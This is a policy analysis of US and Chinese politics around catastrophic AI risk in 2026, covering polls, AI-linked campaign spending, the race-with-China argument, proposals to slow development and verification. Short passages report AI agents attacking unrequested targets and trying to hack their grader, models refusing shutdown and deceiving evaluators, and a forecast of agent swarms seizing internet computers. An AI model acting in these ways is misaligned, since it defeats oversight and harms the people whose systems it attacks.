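Other Democrats distrust the laboratories at least as much as they fear the technology. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wants to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and that Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used the executives' own warnings against them in his victory speech: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning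 the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." Democrats like these might welcome an official acknowledgment that blamed the companies, but would be suspicious of one that the companies had helped to write.

A primary in North Carolina put the two groups on opposite sides. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, after a Public First committee had spent over $1.6 million on Foushee's behalf, according to Miller and colleagues. Money from allies of one AI company thus helped a supporter of regulation win, which probably did not reassure people who suspect the laboratories' motives. Other Democrats are closer to the investors. Jimmy Panetta of California, who benefited from nearly $600,000 of Leading the Future's money, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

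### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans already worry about the danger that officials would be acknowledging. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. El Balad's Arabic-language report on the poll, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that 30% would pause the development of powerful systems until their safety could be assessed, 47% would slow it down, 14% preferred the current pace, and 5% wanted to go faster. It also reports that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a government warning might carry weight that the companies' own warnings lack.

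CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). An official who acknowledged only misuse would therefore be naming the more common fear.

A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC covered loss of control more directly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Neither party benefits much from this worry, since 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and about four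 in ten trusted neither party on it.

These questions measure worry and support for safeguards, not how voters would judge a president who said AI could cause a catastrophe. Some might find him honest, and others might ask why he had let the companies build it.

### When the question mentions China

Poll answers depend a good deal on how the question presents the race with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) simply asked how important it was for the United States to lead. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology trade group, asked about losing a race to an adversary. Two other polls made people choose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between caution and speed. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes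 a Change Research poll that told voters stricter rules might make America lose its lead.

| Poll | Date and sample | How the question brought in the race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | 22–24 November 2025; 1,978 registered voters | Would it concern you if adversaries like China were winning? | 69% concerned |
| Fox News, in Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
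| Change Research, in Swartz | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China? | A majority for stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in AI? | 43% extremely or very important (Republicans 54%, Democrats 34%) |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | Must the US develop AI faster than China? | Most said yes, but most also wanted to slow down |
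| Quinnipiac, in El Balad | Published 30 September 2026; national | Is it important to keep competing with China? Should safety come before staying ahead? | 69% yes to the first, 81% yes to the second |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026; adults | How important is competing with China, as one government priority among several? | Slightly under half extremely or very important |

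Many Americans want to compete with China when pollsters ask only about China, but most choose safety when they have to pick between the two. In the Change Research poll, more Republicans than Democrats oppose stricter rules, but even Republicans are more likely to support them than oppose them.

The table can't isolate the effect of the word "China", because the pollsters used different samples, dates and answer scales. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to mention China to a random half of one sample and not to the rest. The sponsors of an older poll by the America's New Majority Project concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, though even then only a minority supported rapid development.

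Sponsors also choose wordings that suit them. TechNet's question encourages alarm about a rival. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, offered 1,007 likely voters six forced choices in June 2026, and the option with required safeguards won every time. But the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* explains that this option was explicitly described as stopping AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would oppose. The Fox and Quinnipiac results matter more here because neither pollster was campaigning on the subject.

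The CBS respondents want AI to develop more slowly, but also faster in America than in China. They can have both only if China slows down too or if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. In Pew's poll, 12% thought the United States was ahead, 36% thought China was, and a third weren't sure.

Voters are much less united on working with other governments than on the urgency of regulating AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15–18 May 2026. While 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, respondents split 51% to 49% between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. The question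 didn't mention China, and naming it might have lowered support for coordination further. A Republican president's own voters may therefore be more willing to accept a warning about AI than an international agreement on it.

### Who spent what in 2026

The two AI networks together spent about as much as a large single-issue lobby, and neither won a clear victory. NDTV Profit reported the following totals, and Public First supplied its own figure.

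| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and other investors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
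| Spent on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

By these figures, Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but we can learn little about voters from the comparison because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. It did worse where the outcome was in doubt. Senator Darline Graham lost in heavily Republican South Carolina although the network and an allied committee had spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Two House candidates also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 supporting each of them.

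Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Even in that race, money doesn't explain much of the result, since Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one. The win also provoked opposition, mobilising safety advocates and leading to the protest by OpenAI's employees.

The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

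Both networks largely stayed out of the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and that, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt. Leading the Future says the reason is that money goes further in primaries, where it can make candidates known and influence their positions on AI.

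The same donors gave far more outside these networks. According to Miller and colleagues, Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle, mainly to Republicans, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republican campaigns. NDTV Profit puts spending by Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, at more than $445 million, while Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) puts it at $474 million. Musk has many interests besides AI, so not all of his spending should be counted as AI money, but Republican leaders still have reason to care what these donors think.

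### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November voters decided dozens of local measures to restrict data centres and approved nearly all of them. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures in ten states and reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. A consultancy quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

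Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Gina Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium on new data centres in Texas, unseated Governor Greg Abbott even though he had abruptly announced a halt to new permits. In an NBC exit poll cited by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

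Republicans had hoped to win support for the AI industry by pointing to the race with China. But Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

Sceptics say, with good evidence, that voters complain about AI to pollsters and then vote on other things. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. In a Marquette poll of Wisconsin, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but voted for Republican candidates anyway.

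Opposing a data centre is also different from fearing a catastrophe. Survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres in August 2026 and report in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that 65% opposed having one in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A government could say nothing about loss of control and still face most of this opposition.

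The researchers do report one result that counts against the sceptics. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and some people may have come to oppose data centres because Democratic candidates they already liked were campaigning against them. Jacobson's *Ballot box uprising reveals 'thorny issue' likely to aggravate GOP for years* quotes Joseph Lopez, a Republican strategist in Texas, who thinks the buildings matter as a "concrete local embodiment of the broader AI anxiety". He may be right, but the NBC question can't confirm it because it asked about AI and data centres together.

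### Voters or donors

Officials who keep quiet about catastrophic risk because they fear voters' reactions are probably making a mistake. About three in four Americans already share the concern, and most want more caution even when pollsters remind them of China. If voters rank AI low among their priorities, as sceptics argue, few will punish or reward a politician for admitting a danger they already believe in.

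Losing support from donors and allies is a more plausible risk. An acknowledgment would offend people who give Republicans very large sums, and some of those people, or their friends, have also advised the White House. How much it would offend them is a guess. The figures show how much money the donors could withhold, but not what wording would lead them to withhold it. Several of their companies signed Trump's accord in September, so at least some of them can accept mild language about risk. Trump cannot run for president again, so he depends less on donors than a Republican who hopes to succeed him.

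Leading the Future can get much of what it wants without winning over the public. Its spokesman pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a determined minority can block it. Both networks also spent most heavily in primaries, where few people vote and a well-funded opponent can end a career before the general election. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending, and that may well be true in general elections.

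## The American argument that admitting the risk would help China win

"Beat China" won Republicans few votes in November, but it remains central to the administration's case against slowing AI down. Some officials also use it against talking about the danger at all. The argument has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI is decisive, so a country that falls behind may never catch up.
2. An official admission would slow American work, through new rules, public fear, refused building permits, lost investment or trouble hiring.
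3. China would not slow down in return.
4. If China promised to slow down, nobody could check whether it kept the promise.

If all four claims hold, a government that admits the risk handicaps its own side in a race it must not lose. But most of the argument is about slowing down, and an admission is only a statement. It does no harm unless it slows American work, even if the race is decisive and China would never hold back.

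### What officials have said about the race

David Sacks raised the problem of verification on Fox News in September 2026, days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. In the Cold War, American negotiators could check many Soviet promises about missiles, and Ronald Reagan's motto was "trust, but verify". With China, Sacks said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify", so it would be foolish to hand Beijing "the whole ball game" (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)).

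In June, he had already connected the race with public fear. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him calling that fear "almost like a moral panic" and worrying that the country might "overreact and shoot ourselves in the foot", and so give the technology away. He compared the demands for government intervention to those over climate change and saw very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

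Kat Cammack, a Republican representative from Florida, criticised the warnings more directly. She argued in National Review that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes her and also reports her claim that China's leaders are working to exploit Americans' fears. In her view, they win whenever the United States makes itself "slower, more expensive and more afraid to experiment".

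Trump made a similar argument on a trip to Ireland in September, when he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). On the 29th, the day he signed the accord with six AI companies, he said the race would have only a winner and a loser and doubted that anyone could come second, MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026) reported. He had been more open to safeguards in July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said then that his administration was considering controls, though he wanted to balance them against staying ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

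Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats America's lead in AI as its main defence. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and indicated that even the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). He also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

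These speakers object to different things. Bessent opposes a pause, and Sacks's point about verification is a reason to distrust an agreement. Cammack and Trump dislike frightening talk about AI, which comes closest to objecting to officially acknowledging the risk.

The race argument is also older than the current models, and companies helped spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang later warned about superintelligence, in November 2026. Companies that want contracts or lighter rules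 have an obvious reason to talk about China, but they may still be right, and Transformer acknowledges that some of them believe the argument.

### Whether a lead would last

In most industries a country can fall behind and recover. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, draws on Chris Brose, president of the defence firm Anduril, to explain why AI might be different. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more of its own. But AI systems can help build better AI systems. If the leader's better models therefore improve faster, the follower falls further behind each month, and Brose thinks it might never catch up.

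This is a serious argument, and it's the best reason to think that a few months could matter, but it also makes the danger harder to play down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the same process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, as his first reason for slowing down. He fears that it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Someone who thinks AI will soon improve itself so quickly that no rival could catch up can hardly dismiss loss of control as science fiction, and coming first may not be worth much if the winner can't control what it has built.

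The evidence so far doesn't show a runaway leader either. If a small lead grew by itself, the gap between American and Chinese models should be widening, but officials in Trump's administration warn that Chinese laboratories are quickly closing it, according to Mint's *How America’s dizzying AI strategy plays into China’s hands*. A defender of Brose's view can answer that self-improvement has barely begun. Amodei dates the sharp acceleration only to the summer of 2026, so the older pattern may not hold.

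It is also unclear what winning would mean. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country could win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the ecosystem everyone else builds on. The second depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and he thinks China is already ahead in these. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. A country could have the best model in the world and still lose that contest, and the months of delay that worry Sacks would have little effect on the outcome.

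Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* rejects the idea of a race that America must win at all costs, both as a description of what is happening and as a guide to policy. A more modest objection is that a technological lead can be very valuable without being permanent. If so, Washington would have to weigh it against other things it values, including a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Whether a warning slows anyone down

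If a rule requires a developer to wait for an agency's approval, and the agency takes three months, the model comes out three months later. Sacks had this kind of delay in mind when he warned against "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines in the United States. A statement that AI could cause a catastrophe sets no waiting period, so it can slow development only by changing what legislators, voters, planning boards, investors or engineers do.

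Nobody appears to have measured such a slowdown after earlier warnings, and the rough record suggests there wasn't one. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause, governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and Biden issued his executive order on AI. Amodei writes that models at that time could not act coherently as agents. By 2026 agents were breaking into companies' servers, and he thought progress had become drastically faster. This is weak evidence, since progress might have been even faster without the warnings, but any slowing effect was too small to stand out.

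Some officials have also acknowledged the danger without slowing down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Homeland Security Newswire. His order to use AI systems more widely acknowledged that they might not do what people intend. After leaving his White House post, Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" in the same June interview in which he complained of panic.

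Public fear might still have an effect, though more slowly, by making building permits for data centres harder to get. Trump warned in August that the backlash against data centres risked giving China the upper hand, according to The Straits Times. But that backlash grew while he was dismissing the risks of AI, so it didn't need an official warning, although one could add to it.

The best evidence on hiring comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who is an interested party. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. If so, talking about risk attracts some engineers, although it may deter others from applying. The effect on investors is just as uncertain, since some would fear regulation and others might take a government warning as proof that the technology is powerful.

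The objectors can reasonably answer that a warning from Trump might affect behaviour more than earlier warnings did, because it would reach people who had ignored them. But nobody has observed this effect, so its size is a guess, and the rest of the race argument can't make up for that lack of evidence.

### How long the lead is, and what a delay would cost

AI ability has no single scale, so people usually express the American lead as the time China takes to match an American model. Sacks put the lead at "six to nine months" in June and concluded that "every month counts". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. It compared when models from each country reached the same score on an index combining many standard tests.

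Such an estimate has several limits:

- It covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic held Mythos back in the spring, so the best American model can be well ahead of the best one that anyone has scored. Chinese laboratories can hold models back too.
- A model can be tuned to do well on familiar tests and still disappoint in practical work.
- An average since 2023 may be a poor guide to the period after the summer of 2026, if self-improvement has begun to matter.

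The lead may also differ from one skill to another. In May, soon after Mythos appeared, Sacks expected Chinese models to have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. If that forecast was right, China was roughly half a year behind in the skill that most alarmed Washington.

If the American lead is between four and seven months, and American companies stop improving their models while Chinese companies continue at their usual speed, the lead shrinks by one month for each month of delay.

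| American delay | If the lead was four months | If the lead was seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Three months ahead | Six months ahead |
| Three months | One month ahead | Four months ahead |
| Six months | Two months behind | One month ahead |

A one-month delay would be tolerable on either estimate. A six-month delay would erase the American lead on the lower estimate and nearly all of it on the higher one, so anyone who expects an admission to cause delays that long has good reason to worry. If American companies slowed to three-quarters of their usual pace for a year instead of stopping, they would lose only three months.

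The argument leaves out China's dependence on American models. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency said that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. Training a model on another model's output to copy its abilities is called distillation. Companies that rely partly on distillation would have less to copy if American models stopped improving. A scholar of international relations argues in *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026) that slowing American AI would also slow China's advances.

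We can add this to the calculation. Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the American delay, and *k* the fraction by which Chinese progress slows during that delay. The remaining lead is then:

*L* − *d* × (1 − *k*)

The table assumes that *k* is zero. If *k* were one half, a six-month delay would reduce a four-month lead by only three months, leaving one month instead of none. Nobody knows the value of *k*, but it is probably above zero, given how much effort the American agencies describe. It would fall as Chinese laboratories became better at original work.

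The calculation also ignores what the United States might gain from the delay, such as better ways of controlling its models or fewer accidents. And it takes the delay as given. If the government published a warning but no company changed its schedule, *d* would be zero and the whole lead would remain.

### What China has said about slowing down

Sacks said that China had "already rejected" a slower pace. The Associated Press article that reports this doesn't quote any Chinese official explicitly rejecting one. It quotes the foreign ministry, which attacked Amodei's essay and complained of fearmongering and confrontation. It also cites Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, which said the two countries can hold substantive discussions only after the United States shows that safety rules bind its own companies.

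That condition does not suggest that China would slow down if Washington merely admitted the risk, so the premise that China would not reciprocate a unilateral statement looks sound. But it does suggest that American reluctance to regulate gives Beijing a reason, or at least an excuse, to do nothing. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing the same week that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, but his call for cooperation fell short of an offer to slow down.

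China is unlikely to slow down by itself while it is behind. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. Whether a joint statement could change these incentives is a separate question.

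Zhang and Du also argue that a laboratory that reports its failures makes everyone safer, but bears the embarrassment alone and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. A government that acknowledges the risk in detail faces the same problem, but it can say that a model might escape its operators without publishing how an earlier model escaped.

### What anyone could verify

Sacks is right that AI is harder to monitor than missiles. The United States could count Soviet silos by satellite, and later treaties let inspectors visit missile bases. A dangerous model is a file that a laboratory can copy, and its training looks much like other work in a data centre. But some AI commitments are easier to check than others.

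| Commitment | What the other country could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Whether reports arrive, and whether they match attacks it has seen itself | Incidents that never leave the laboratory |
| Test models before release | Open-weight models, which it can download and test again | Models that a company keeps for its own use |
| Limit the size of training runs | Large data centres, their power supply and some chip purchases | Work spread over many sites, and more efficient training methods |
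| Limit the use of AI to build better AI | Very little without inspectors inside the laboratory | Almost everything |

The commitments that matter most for the race are in the lower half of the table, so Sacks has a strong case against relying on a Chinese promise to slow down. His case against narrow agreements is weaker. Zhang and Du argue that the United States can cooperate with China on containing AI-enabled cyber incidents because the two countries share software and supply chains that an attack could damage. They argue that this wouldn't require the United States to trust China, share frontier models or slow its own development.

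Sacks himself doesn't always insist on verification. In the May interview he cited the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems as a success, although neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command to check that it has complied. He also thought talking to China about cyber standards was worthwhile, though he expected limited results.

The difficulty of verification is an even weaker objection to an acknowledgment, which contains no promise to verify. If China's statement is insincere, the United States loses nothing as long as it has not slowed its own AI development because of that statement.

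Bessent seems to have accepted something like this distinction. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the new dialogue with China would guard against shared risks, and that he expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The headline of The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* presented the speech as one that would not slow America down. Two months earlier, Bessent had said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, so he evidently thinks he can discuss shared dangers without giving up the race.

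### Amodei's case for slowing down and keeping the lead

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei goes further than Bessent. He wants the United States to admit the risk and slow its companies down while staying ahead of China. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

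Amodei changed his mind because of AI's growing part in building its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, straying as far from its makers' intentions, could within 6–12 months take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast.

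He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
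3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let evaluators confirm it. In the November sequel, he calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

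According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks replied that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. That is a fair challenge to any one company, but it fits badly with his warning about China, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the American lead as much as a compulsory one. He may have doubted that the companies would slow down.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. But if China keeps its pace, each month the United States delays for safety work shortens its lead by a month, and that lead is only four to seven months. His plan therefore works only if China slows down too, by agreement or because it lacks the means to go faster.

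Amodei relies on computer chips for the second possibility. American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. He wrote in January that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that helping its AI industry during those years would be a mistake, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His company, Anthropic, makes the same case in its paper on two scenarios for 2028, writing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that the controls have defended it. If the controls hold Chinese laboratories back enough, American ones could slow down and still be ahead. Anthropic would also face weaker Chinese competitors, but Amodei could still be right about the chips.

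Critics object to this combination for two reasons. Leavy thinks it would make America lose the race, because evaluators and tests before release would hinder American open-weight models while Chinese ones spread through the developing world. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises America for promoting its own companies while trying to slow China's progress, a habit it traces to the sweeping export controls of October 2022. On this view, Washington would undermine both aims by asking Beijing to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. Beijing could reasonably suspect that the safety talk was part of the same effort.

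The Cold War gives some support to Amodei. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for decades, and the two superpowers still signed several treaties limiting nuclear weapons during that time. But each side had enough weapons to destroy the other, so neither was asking the other to accept a permanent second place. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". If Washington will not relax the controls whatever China does, it cannot offer to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint. Hal Brands argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that the United States could slow down and keep its lead, but he says it would first have to get serious about securing Chinese restraint.

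The administration has not been very firm about limiting chip exports. Mint reports that Trump began his second term by promoting American chip exports widely, and that a year later his officials were warning about Chinese progress and considering a ban on Chinese models. A president who admitted the risk and slowed American laboratories but kept selling advanced chips to China would give up the part of Amodei's plan meant to protect the American lead.

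## Why China's development-first policy sits badly with talk of catastrophe

China's leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than America's do. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that the "risks of losing control of technology" were increasingly prominent. He added that the consequences could be serious if governance failed to keep up, according to ARY News' *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). Three weeks later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control.

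China's leaders want AI in nearly every industry and public service within a few years. If they thought it might kill large numbers of people, one would expect them to slow that programme down or attach strict conditions to it, but so far they have done little of either for that reason. They can mention the danger fairly easily, but it would be much harder to rank it above growth or make somebody responsible for preventing it.

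### Development as a form of security

Chinese officials describe their general approach as "coordinating development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase can cover a faulty chatbot, a foreign cyberattack and a threat to Communist Party rule. In 2014 Xi said that development is the foundation of security and that security is the condition for development. The five-year plan for 2021–2025 devoted a whole part to coordinating the two.

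The two aims are equal on paper, but officials and policy scholars often add that failing to develop is itself the greatest insecurity. They reason that a country that falls behind in an important technology becomes poorer and depends on foreigners, who can cut off its supplies or threaten it. By this logic, a safety rule that delays AI also creates a danger, and its supporters must show that the rule prevents a bigger one.

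That is a sensible test for most rules, but it works less well for catastrophes, because a country can usually make up for a few years of slower growth but may never recover from mass death. Defenders of the doctrine can answer that Chinese restraint would achieve little if American companies built the dangerous system anyway.

The State Council, China's cabinet, applied the doctrine to AI in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" opinions, which direct ministries and local governments to spread AI through the economy. They set a target for the use of AI agents and other new smart products to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. They also ask officials to tolerate trial and error in applying AI. A paragraph on safety near the end covers opaque models, hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact) and discrimination. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but doesn't mention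 weapons or loss of control.

In a report on AI safety governance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026), a think tank under the industry ministry, described AI Plus as a "development flywheel" that needs a "safety core" inside it. In this metaphor, safety keeps development going steadily, whereas someone worried about catastrophe would also want a way to slow or stop it.

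The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026–2030, follow a similar pattern. The Central Committee adopted them in October 2025 and made coordinating development and security one of six guiding principles. It called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications, and then for better laws, policies and ethical rules. A separate passage lists AI alongside biology, nuclear technology and space as an emerging field in which China should strengthen its national security, but the Central Committee did not say that AI itself might escape control.

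A comprehensive AI law could have turned some of this into firm obligations. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023. Later plans from the national legislature were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law was still under consideration but no longer an urgent priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation. Instead, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for ethical rules and risk monitoring. Experts were still circulating drafts of a separate law a year later.

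The missing law is weak evidence that Beijing doesn't believe in the danger. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that has grown cautious about any binding new law and prefers to update technical guidance every year. Officials can also stop a company without a special statute. In 2020, regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. But without a law, developers can't know in advance what would make the government stop them.

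### What officials have said about losing control

The statements have become more specific since 2025. The table below lists four of them. Its description of Framework 2.0 follows Sheehan and Singer, and its last entry is that framework's successor, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration.

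| Statement | What it contains on control | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | AI brings risks never met before and must be "controllable" | Officials are to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Humans should keep the final decision; circuit breakers for "extreme situations" | Nothing binding |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | AI must "always" be under human control | A general call for laws, warning systems and emergency response |
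| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Models have refused to shut down and deceived their evaluators; AI's development might outrun human control | Nothing binding; research on common guidelines for catastrophic risk |

According to the official summary of his Politburo remarks, Xi said that AI should be controllable, a general term that officials could equally apply to infrastructure or financial markets. The summary doesn't mention loss of control. Xi's three systems for monitoring, warning and response then reappeared in AI Plus and in Framework 3.0, and he called for much the same in Shanghai. The repetition shows that the policy is settled, but none of these texts specifies what should trigger the emergency response.

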